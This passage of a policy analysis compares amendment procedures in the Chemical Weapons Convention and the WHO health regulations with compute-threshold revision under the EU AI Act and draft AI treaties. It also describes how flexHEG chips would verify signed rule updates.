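The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a slow procedure for amendments and a faster one for changes to the annexes. An amendment needs a special conference, which takes place only if a third of the parties support it. There, a majority of all the parties (currently 97 states) must vote yes, and a single no vote blocks the amendment. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it. Thirty days after the last of those ratifications, the amendment binds all the parties, including any that abstained or stayed away.

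The faster procedure covers annex changes that are purely administrative or technical. It is also compulsory for any change to the Annex on Chemicals, however important, so nobody can delay a new listing by arguing that it is too political for this procedure. The drafters excluded the annex rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site in another party's territory, and parts of the rules on confidential information, presumably because states were least willing to let those provisions change without their express consent.

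| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal's consequences | 60 days from receipt |
| The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends approval or rejection | 90 days from receipt |
| Any party may object to the recommendation | 90 days after receiving it |
| If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides | At its next session |
| An approved change enters into force for every party | 180 days after the Director-General's notice, unless the Council recommends or the conference decides on another period |

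If no state objects, the Council's recommendation becomes final. This is tacit acceptance, but a single objection sends the proposal to the conference, which treats it as a matter of substance. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties then seek consensus and, if they fail, decide by two thirds of those present and voting. They also settle any dispute about whether the change is technical. A state that loses the vote has to follow the new rule, as it would after a Montreal adjustment.

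A single party can also object when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, and its objection sends the proposal to the conference.

With no objection, a change can take up to 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days from proposal to entry into force. An objection adds the wait for the next session of the conference. Regular sessions are annual, so an objection just after one could bring the total to about two years. The parties could shorten the wait with a special session, which Article VIII allows at the request of the Council, or of one member supported by a third of the others. The OPCW must normally convene it within 30 days. The conference can also replace the 180 days with a shorter period.

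### The Novichok listing

In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same type of poison. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack. Russia has denied both the attack and ever having made Novichoks.

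None of the Novichoks was on the treaty's schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. Publishing a list of controlled chemicals can therefore help people who want to make chemical weapons.

Two rival proposals followed. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. At the end of November Russia proposed five additions:

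- Groups 1 and 2 were smaller subsets of the same two families.
- Group 3 was one further Novichok.
- Group 4 consisted of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons.
- Group 5 consisted of chemicals that some sources had described as Novichoks. OPCW's staff concluded that they didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

The Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission. Russia "disassociated" itself from the consensus, which no Council member had done before, according to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. This was largely symbolic, because the Council still issued the recommendation. On 25 February the Council declined to recommend Russia's proposals because its members disagreed over group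 5.

McLeish reports that on 9 April Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the Council's refusal to recommend Russia's proposal. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* dates the Russian objection to 10 April. Either way, it came only days before the deadline. Russia's foreign ministry called the Western text "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and suggested considering the two proposals as a package. Britain's ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW.

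Russia then proposed talks among the four sponsoring governments to merge the texts. The Western sponsors talked to Russia but refused to merge the texts, and insisted that the conference decide on each proposal separately. In September 2019 Russia dropped group 5, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The two decisions, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), added four entries, numbered 13 to 16. They were the first changes to Schedule 1 since the treaty began, and entered into force on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

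### What the two objections changed

Without Russia's objection, the Western proposal would have become final in mid-April 2019 and entered into force around mid-October. The objection delayed entry into force by about eight months, from 360 days after the proposal to 600.

The delay may have helped Russia. A party doesn't have to declare a facility for newly listed chemicals if it has dismantled the facility before the listing takes effect. According to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichoks came from a research centre at Shikhany. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the centre, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that finishing in time would spare Russia from declaring it. There is no evidence that Russia objected for this reason, but any state could object to a listing to gain time for dismantling a facility.

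Burundi's objection instead kept Russia's proposal under consideration after the Council had turned it down. Two of the four new entries, the single Novichok and the carbamates, came from that proposal. Even Britain had told the Council that it agreed with the staff's assessment of both groups, so the dispute over group 5 had been delaying additions that hardly anyone opposed. The conference gave Russia a reason to drop group 5. Russia could have submitted a new proposal, but that would have meant starting the process over.

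Russia probably couldn't have defeated the Western proposal in a vote. Two days after adopting the new entries, the same conference voted on a budget that included money for a team identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria, which Russia strongly opposed. The budget passed by 106 to 19 with 17 abstentions, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. Opponents would have needed 42 of those 125 votes to block it. A vote on nerve agents would not have split the parties exactly the same way, but Russia would have had to more than double its support. Russia seems to have moved towards a compromise because it was likely to lose.

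The agreed list still has gaps. Entry 15 covers a single compound rather than a whole family, as entries 13 and 14 do, so a weapons maker could switch to a close relative of that compound without triggering a declaration. Costanzi and Koblentz recommend adding the rest of that family, a second missing Novichok family and more carbamates. Each addition would need a new proposal, which could draw a new objection.

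Laboratories and governments had 180 days to prepare before the changes entered into force. The OPCW published its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* in January 2020, almost five months before that date. Parties had to report sites working with the new chemicals, and the OPCW had to inspect those that already existed. Laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes were exempt.

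The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says the change entered into force for Canada, a sponsor of the Western proposal, on 5 February 2021. Under the convention, the change had taken effect for every party eight months earlier. The later date may reflect a step in Canadian law.

### Rejection and reservation in the health regulations

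The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the International Health Regulations, whose current version dates from 2005. The Regulations require countries to watch for outbreaks and report serious ones, and they limit the travel and trade restrictions that countries may impose in response. A party or the Director-General can propose an amendment, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopts it. The Director-General then notifies every state, which starts two periods, one for rejecting the amendment and one before it enters into force.

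A state has three choices under Articles 59, 61 and 62:

- **Do nothing.** The amendment binds the state when the second clock runs out.
- **Reject the amendment.** It never enters into force for that state, which stays under the previous version. No other state can challenge the rejection.
- **Enter a reservation.** The state accepts the amendment except for some part of it. A partial rejection counts as a reservation.

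If at least a third of the other states object to a reservation within a set period (six months in the 2005 text), the Director-General asks the reserving state to consider withdrawing it. If the state refuses, the Assembly can disallow the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations. The text then does not enter into force for that state until it withdraws the reservation. Rejecting the whole text is therefore easier than objecting to two paragraphs, because it receives less scrutiny.

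A rejection or reservation that arrives late has no effect. A state that only needs time to change its laws can instead submit a declaration, which gives it up to a year after the amendment enters into force to finish. But the amendment binds the state during that year, so the declaration doesn't help a government that can't consent without its parliament.

### The shorter deadline of 2022

Before the coronavirus pandemic, the parties had amended the 2005 Regulations only once, in 2014, to recognise that yellow fever vaccination protects for life. At the time, states had 18 months to reject an amendment, and it entered into force after 24 months. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of changes, which WHO (2022) put before that year's Assembly. Governments agreed only on the part about deadlines. According to Health Policy Watch, a news service, the compromise gave states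 ten months to reject future amendments, instead of the nine in an earlier draft, and 12 months to put them into effect instead of six.

| Time from the Director-General's notice | Old rule | Rule since 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to reject or reserve | 18 months | 10 months |
| Entry into force | 24 months | 12 months |

The old deadlines still applied to the amendment that changed them. WHO gave notice of it on 31 May 2022, and it entered into force on 31 May 2024. The Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments the next day.

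Under the health regulations, a government that rejects a faster procedure stays on the slower one, while the faster one applies to everyone else. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter deadlines, so they kept the longer ones for the next round. SOLAS and the Montreal Protocol have no equivalent rule.

### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

The amendments of 1 June 2024 created a new level of alert, the pandemic emergency. They also made solidarity and equity principles of the Regulations and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries that need help meeting their obligations, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. WHO notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to refuse them, and the amendments entered into force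 on 19 September 2025.

The United States rejected all of them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The previous administration had proposed the shorter period. Under the old timetable, the United States could have waited until March 2026.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave their reasons in a joint statement published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They argued that the amendments expanded WHO's authority over responses to health emergencies, had received too little public input, and used vague terms. They also objected to WHO's role in promoting "equitable access" to health products and argued that the text did too little to address political influence and censorship during outbreaks, most notably from China. The amendments would have bound the United States even after it left WHO. The accompanying HHS press release,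 *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions.

The claim about lockdowns is wrong, because the recommendations WHO can issue when it declares an emergency are non-binding advice under the Regulations. The complaint about vagueness is fairer, since a government can't easily tell what a duty to promote equity would require. But vague duties are hard to enforce against a government that reads them narrowly. The complaint about public input partly concerns the procedure, since tacit acceptance lets a government take on new duties without a vote in its legislature. In this case, however, the United States could refuse without losing anything, which was not true of the shipping charge.

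Despite the American rejection, the United States remained subject to the version of the Regulations that includes the 2014 and 2022 amendments.

### Who else refused

*Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation from after December 2025, showed three versions of the Regulations in force at once among 197 parties.

| Version in force | Parties | Which |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 | All the others |
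| With the 2014 and 2022 amendments | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States |
| With the 2014 amendment only | 4 | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |

WHO (2024) had told the last four states that they had until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia did so in the final week, and WHO listed their rejections in a letter that spring. The Netherlands did not, so the 2024 amendments were due to bind it from 19 September 2026. Unless it had withdrawn its rejection of the 2022 amendments by then, it would be bound by a fourth version of the Regulations, with the 2024 amendments but not those of 2022. According to the same letter, no state had objected to other governments' reservations.

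Many of these governments weren't opposed to the amendments. The Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out*, a critical commentary on New Zealand's decision, counted five outright rejections, by Argentina, Israel, Italy, New Zealand and the United States. Another seven countries rejected the amendments because they needed more time. Germany also rejected them at first, because its constitution requires a law to ratify such changes. It later withdrew its rejection, and the amendments entered into force for Germany on 23 February 2026. For the governments that needed more time, rejection served much the same purpose as the temporary exemption under SOLAS.

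In New Zealand the reason was political. Winston Peters, the foreign minister, wrote that decisions about New Zealanders' health should be made in Wellington, not Geneva. Yet Ashley Bloomfield, who had run New Zealand's health ministry during the pandemic, co-chaired the group that negotiated the amendments. A later United Nations vote on a non-binding declaration about pandemic preparedness suggests that several of the outright rejections reflected a wider attitude to WHO rather than disagreement with particular clauses. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against the declaration and New Zealand abstained, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Humiliating’: Clark slams NZ for abstaining from pandemic vote*.

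### A delay for everyone, or different rules

Under the chemical weapons procedure, all parties stay under the same list, but one government can delay a change for all of them. The amendments to the health regulations took effect on schedule despite the rejections, but about one party in fifteen ended up under an older version. Even without an objection, both procedures can take about a year.

The health regulations can work with several versions in force because the versions overlap. A pandemic emergency is by definition also a "public health emergency of international concern", the older level of alert, so one declaration by WHO counts under every version. Countries that rejected the 2024 text still have to report outbreaks. They also gain no obvious commercial advantage over countries that accepted it, so one government's rejection gives others little reason to reject it too.

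A compute limit would put much more pressure on the states that accepted it. Suppose a treaty lowered its limit from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and let states reject the change. Developers in a rejecting state could keep training with four times as much computation as their competitors, without the checks that applied elsewhere. That would give companies a reason to move their largest training runs there and other governments a reason to reject the next reduction.

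The chemical weapons procedure avoids that problem, but one objection would leave the limit at 10^26 FLOP for every developer until the parties had met and voted. If training methods were improving quickly, the lower limit could be out of date by the time it took effect. Two thirds of the parties could end the delay by outvoting the objector, but if chips accepted only rules that every approver had signed, one approver could block an update permanently.

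## Who can change a compute threshold now: the EU AI Act and draft AI treaties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold that is already in force, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number without a new law. No treaty sets a compute threshold yet, but researchers have drafted treaties that would, with very different rules on who could revise it.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

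The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing the dangers they pose. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

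A developer can contest the presumption by showing that a model over the threshold does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's legal blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. These two corrections make an outdated threshold less harmful. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans poisons that are missing from its lists.

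Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission decides when that is, and the article sets no review date. Reasons for a change include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act allows the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, but the Commission said in its 2024 answers that the aim is to single out the most advanced models, so a revision might well raise it.

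No change to the threshold had entered into force by 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the Commission received the power to make one. The official text of that date still set it at 10^25 FLOP. That text included the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that did not change Article 51. In 2024 the Commission had said only that its AI Office would monitor developments and that it might update the threshold.

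### Three months for Parliament or the Council to object

The Commission would change the number by a delegated act, a rule that it makes under a power the EU's legislature has given it. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission first consults experts from every member state, who advise but have no vote. After adopting the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit. The act enters into force if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

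This resembles tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. But a state that objects under SOLAS exempts itself, whereas an objection by Parliament or the Council stops the act for the whole EU. Under the EU's founding treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object (361 of 720). The Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large share of the governments, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that dislikes a new threshold would have to persuade many other governments, or Parliament, to object.

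If it failed, the new number would apply to developers on its territory anyway. The AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies in every member state without national legislation, so a government couldn't delay the change by not passing a law. It would be much like a party outvoted on a Montreal Protocol adjustment, except that the party can leave that one treaty, while a member state would have to leave the EU.

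Unlike the SOLAS parties, Parliament and the Council can each revoke the Commission's power at any time or oppose its renewal. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless one of the two institutions objects at least three months before the term ends. Revocation doesn't undo acts already in force, so an institution that missed its chance to object to a new threshold would need a further delegated act or new legislation to reverse it.

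Developers would have little time to adjust if the threshold fell. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, developers are presumed to know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. But if the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP partway through a planned run of 8 × 10^24, the model would cross a threshold its developer had expected to stay under. The developer could still finish training but would take on new duties.

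### A yearly review without a voting rule

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, reports that they generally set lower compute thresholds than existing law. The proposals also call for revising the thresholds periodically as algorithms improve, but an agreement to review a threshold does not determine who may change it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Miotti expected both thresholds to fall over time. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the 10^24 threshold, but the draft has no rule on how they would vote. It gives an international agency the job of adjusting the thresholds, but the parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency.

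Until the agency existed, changing the threshold would probably require an ordinary amendment. The draft has no amendment clause, so the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and a change would bind only the states that accepted it. Once the agency existed, it could change the threshold for every party, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft gives a state that disagrees no right to object, but the state could withdraw on six months' notice after explaining which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

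### The 30-day power in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, has worked out the procedure in more detail. Its researchers want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Their draft is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would set three thresholds:

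| Threshold | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Ban |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same three numbers.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body and could recall that person. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and any member could veto approval.

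Silence would therefore have the opposite effect from silence under SOLAS. If the two governments did nothing for 30 days, the old threshold would return. It is unclear whether the Director-General could then impose the same change for another 30 days.

The rule for non-urgent changes is ambiguous. One clause has the technical body propose changes, and another lets it make them, subject to a veto. If a change stands unless one of the two governments vetoes it, the procedure is a form of tacit acceptance. But the draft also requires consensus for every "proactive" decision of the Executive Council. If that covers threshold changes, both governments have to agree to each change, and either can block one by not replying.

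The draft allows thresholds to be raised or lowered, though the emergency power is mainly useful for lowering them. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. It also lets a single government block tighter limits, because one refusal would reverse an emergency reduction. Their commentary mentions the chemical weapons treaty's simpler procedure for technical changes as a possible addition. Two thirds of the parties to that treaty can outvote an objector, whereas nobody could outvote the United States or China under the draft.

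Governments could also keep the same numerical limit but change how operations are counted. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, uses the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A training run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers would be legal under Miotti's cap of 10^24, but it would count as 1.2 × 10^24 under MIRI's definition, because each 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations. MIRI's technical body could also propose changes to such definitions, which would work like revising a warming factor under the Montreal Protocol.

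### States without a veto

Parties to MIRI's agreement that aren't on the Executive Council would have to follow the thresholds without a vote on them. They could recommend changes, and the council could invite them to discussions, but it would not have to act on their advice. They would have no vote on amendments to the agreement's articles either. The council would send each amendment to all the parties with an explanation, and it would take effect once the council's members agreed. By contrast, amendments to the Montreal Protocol bind only the states that ratify them.

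A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that one state building superintelligence would endanger all the others, and that a small council can respond quickly. If they are right about the danger, an opt-out would defeat the purpose of the agreement. But a government won't let two rivals or allies rewrite its obligations unless it accepts that premise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states with substantial economic and military power will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave the council's membership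 to negotiation. Each additional council member would add a veto, making the thresholds harder to change.

| | EU AI Act | Miotti's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the number | The Commission | An agency yet to be created | The Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council |
| Vote | None, unless Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | Not specified | Both the United States and China must agree to keep an emergency change |
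| Speed | Three to six months after adoption, or less if both institutions agree | Not specified, with a review at least yearly | Immediate in an emergency |
| Direction | Either | Expected to fall, though the agency could lift the ban | Either |
| Options for a dissenting state | Seek a majority against the change | Withdraw on six months' notice | Withdraw on 12 months' notice and give up its larger chip clusters |

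### How often the numbers would have to change

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10^24 limit would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to keep covering models of the same ability. A limit set at a tenth of the dangerous level would lose that margin in a little over two years. Methods would become about five times as efficient during the 18 months that a SOLAS amendment needs after adoption, and about 1.7 times as efficient during the EU's longest objection period.

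Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A yearly conference could easily miss a jump like that until developers had already used it, which is the best argument for some kind of emergency power.

MIRI's draft treaty would mainly rely on restricting research that makes training more efficient, so that the thresholds stay useful for longer. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the thresholds would otherwise keep falling until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. States that refused to restrict research would have to revise the thresholds more often.

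The technical body would also test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve. These tests would serve the same purpose as the expert assessments under the Montreal Protocol, but the evidence would come from smaller models than those the agreement was meant to prevent.

Lowering the ban's compute threshold can make the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters out of date. The draft would exempt from monitoring any cluster with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes secretly breaking the ban impractical. If the ban dropped to 10^23 FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in about 73 days. The draft therefore lets the Director-General change the cluster limit under the same emergency power. Scher and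 colleagues suggest eight chips as a possible lower limit, but that would only double the time to 146 days. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find, so governments might not be able to enforce much lower limits even if they agreed on them.

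## How flexHEG chips would receive new rules

Regulators and inspectors would apply the thresholds in the AI Act and the draft treaties to developers. On flexHEG chips, a new threshold would arrive as a software update, so the chips would need a way to distinguish agreed updates from forged ones, and states would have to decide whose agreement an update requires. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic configuration and examine several variations.

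### What happens when an update arrives

The check relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. Each approver, a state or bloc whose signature an update needs, signs with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't produce one. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor when it assembled the device.

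Anyone who replaced those keys at the factory could later write the chip's rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose posting observers from each major bloc at the production sites and thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

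Suppose the approvers agree to lower a training limit from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They put the new ruleset into a file of firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. A program computes the file's hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes, and each approver signs the hash. In *Governable AI* (2025), a separate design for enforcing rules on AI systems, the private key used for signing is stored on a USB device that receives the hash and returns a signature.

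The approvers can send the file and signatures by any route, including to chips with no internet connection, because tampering on the way would make the signature check fail. The guarantee processor recomputes the file's hash and tests each signature against the stored public keys. The sample code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* ignores unknown signers, counts each approver only once, and accepts the file when the count reaches the required number.

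The device then has to prevent the owner from going back to the old rules. With rollback protection, it keeps a version number in secure memory and won't run any version older than that. Once an owner has installed version 8, the device won't run version 7, even though version 7's signatures are still genuine.

Rollback protection cannot make an owner install version 8. Each update therefore expires after a set time, which an onboard clock tracks. When an update expires, the device locks down until the owner installs a current version.

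Periodic licences could also make devices adopt new rules. A device would need a fresh licence to keep operating, and each licence would specify the oldest firmware version the device could still run. Frequent licences would spread new rules faster but make more work for data centres. A data diode, a link that lets data flow in only one direction, could deliver licences to an isolated site without letting its secrets out. If a device measured the length of its licence by counting its own operating cycles instead of using a clock, its owner could save up permitted time by leaving it idle.

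Attackers can also target the signature check itself. On some existing devices, disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check can make the device accept unauthorised firmware. A common defence is to repeat the important steps and compare the results.

### The basic configuration

Aarne and Petrie think a simple arrangement would probably work:

- Every approver must sign a new update.
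- Each update expires after a set time, for example three months.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current update.

Requiring every signature protects states from rules that serve one group's political aims, but it also means the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will allow. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a small set of approvers, mostly major states or blocs, and suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. A larger group would probably include a more risk-tolerant member, and it would take longer to agree.

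The lifetime sets the longest time an owner can put off a new rule. If version 7 has a three-month lifetime and an owner installs it on 1 January, the owner can keep using it until the end of March, even if the approvers sign version 8 on 20 January. Aarne and Petrie suggest shorter lifetimes, such as one month, for the earliest versions, because engineers will still be finding bugs. Lifetimes could then lengthen, and shorten again if AI began to change faster.

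States could instead ask owners to prove which version they were running and retaliate against those who had not updated. But a government might secretly delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

Extensions address deadlock among approvers. Suppose five approvers can't agree on version 8 before version 7 expires. Without an extension, every chip would lock down, and an approver that could tolerate this better than the others could demand concessions for its signature. If three of the five can extend version 7, the chips keep running under the existing rules.

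Extension also favours the existing rules. An approver that prefers the limit of 10^26 FLOP can refuse to sign a lower one and expect the others to extend the old version. The others could refuse to extend it, but that would shut down their own chips.

Under *Technical Options*, a change to a number within a preset range could need signatures from fewer approvers than a change to the whole system, much as the Montreal Protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An update could also change who signs future updates and how many signatures are required. If a narrow majority could make that kind of update, it could remove the other approvers' protection altogether.

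### Blocking an update under k-of-n signing

The main alternative to unanimity is k-of-n signing, in which an update is valid once it has k of the n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie consider giving votes to major multinational companies.

A state can block an update alone if the other voters together have fewer than k votes. If the state has v votes, the others have n − v, so it needs:

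v > n − k

Suppose states A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and an update needs k = 7 of the n = 10 votes. If B refuses to sign, the others still have 7 votes and the update passes. If A refuses, the others have only 6 and it fails. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least *n-k*" votes to block, which is 3 here, but it needs at least n − k + 1, which is 4. Under unanimity, n − k is zero, so their wording would give a veto to a state with no votes.

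Raising the threshold from 7 votes to 8 would also give B a veto, because the other states have only 7 votes between them. How many states have a veto therefore depends on both the threshold and how the votes are distributed.

States without a veto would have reason to worry that a coalition could write rules to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, for political reasons or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, which would bring the system close to requiring unanimity again. The counter-argument is that a supermajority able to overrule any single state could prevent one country from gaining too much power. Governments might accept such a voting rule if they didn't know which of them would end up in the minority.

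### Extending an old ruleset in secret

If one approver's signature were enough for an extension, no group could shut down the chips by refusing to cooperate. But if all five approvers signed a stricter version 8 after learning of a new danger, one of them could secretly sign an extension of version 7 and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that version 8 existed.

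If an extension needs signatures from e of n approvers, any e of them can collude to extend in secret, and any n − e + 1 can block an extension by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures therefore makes a secret extension harder but a shutdown easier. The table shows this trade-off with five approvers.

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to force a lockdown |
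|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two figures always add up to six. Even majority rule gives little protection in a small group, since any two of three approvers could extend in secret or threaten the third with a lockdown. Some might welcome that leverage because it could force reluctant approvers to accept stricter safety rules or share the benefits of AI more fairly.

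Chips could also prove to outsiders which version they were running. A government would then have to explain any missing chips, though it might move them to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Each approver's private key could also be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a system to further research.

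Another option is to accept the lockdown threat and let any approver stop the whole system by withholding its signature. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. Aarne and Petrie say some could see this as justified, given the possible consequences for humanity. They think the veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished models, some of them in critical systems, could keep operating under permanent permissions.

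### A fallback that nobody can revoke

Those permanent permissions form the baseline ruleset, which a chip would revert to when its current ruleset expired. The baseline could allow any computation on small clusters and any workload that authorities had irrevocably approved, so a deadlock would no longer stop all computation. Separate extensions might become unnecessary. States might also accept k-of-n signing more readily, because a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its chips revert to the baseline.

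Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this, because it would shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would also have to be right the first time, because nobody could force owners to install a corrected version. For example, if a loophole let owners join many supposedly small clusters into one large one, it would remain in every chip whose owner declined the fix.

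Deciding how strict to make the baseline ruleset is difficult too. A lenient baseline would let owners ignore the updated rules, while a very strict one would protect owners little more than having no baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect the technical difficulty to keep baseline rulesets out of early flexHEG devices.

### Rules about future rules, and rules that only loosen

A state might be more willing to accept outside control of its chips if some kinds of rule were impossible from the start. In David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, each ruleset would have limited what later rulesets could do. For example, no update could have forced chips to report to the authorities.

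Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, consider this infeasible, at least for early devices. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, precise definitions of terms such as "backdoor" in that language, and a layer of firmware that would have to be almost perfect from the start because nobody could update it. The language would have to be general enough to express future rules but simple enough for people to reason about. Even then, the people who set the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

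A numerical cap is easier to define. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a model for governing AI agents in which a governance body issues signed licences with a computing budget and an expiry date, and flexHEG hardware enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed. This maximum limits how much computing future licences can allow but doesn't prevent unfair conditions within the cap.

Aarne and Petrie describe a one-way ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Designers could achieve much the same result by dropping expiry dates, since owners would then install only the updates that gave them more options. But nobody could force owners to install security fixes either.

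Such a ratchet would make sense only if the initial rules were very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all workloads above a moderate FLOP limit on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. They could start with data centres that run approved models and move research onto the new chips after a general pause. But a compute limit that can't be lowered becomes looser in effect as training methods improve.

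Chip owners could also bind themselves without any outside rule-maker. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could commit its chips to a ruleset that even the developer couldn't remove for a fixed period, and the chips could prove this commitment to others. Rivals could make matching commitments, perhaps on a few chips at a time, and renew them well before they expired, so that each side would have some warning if another failed to renew.

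### Enforced rules or verification alone

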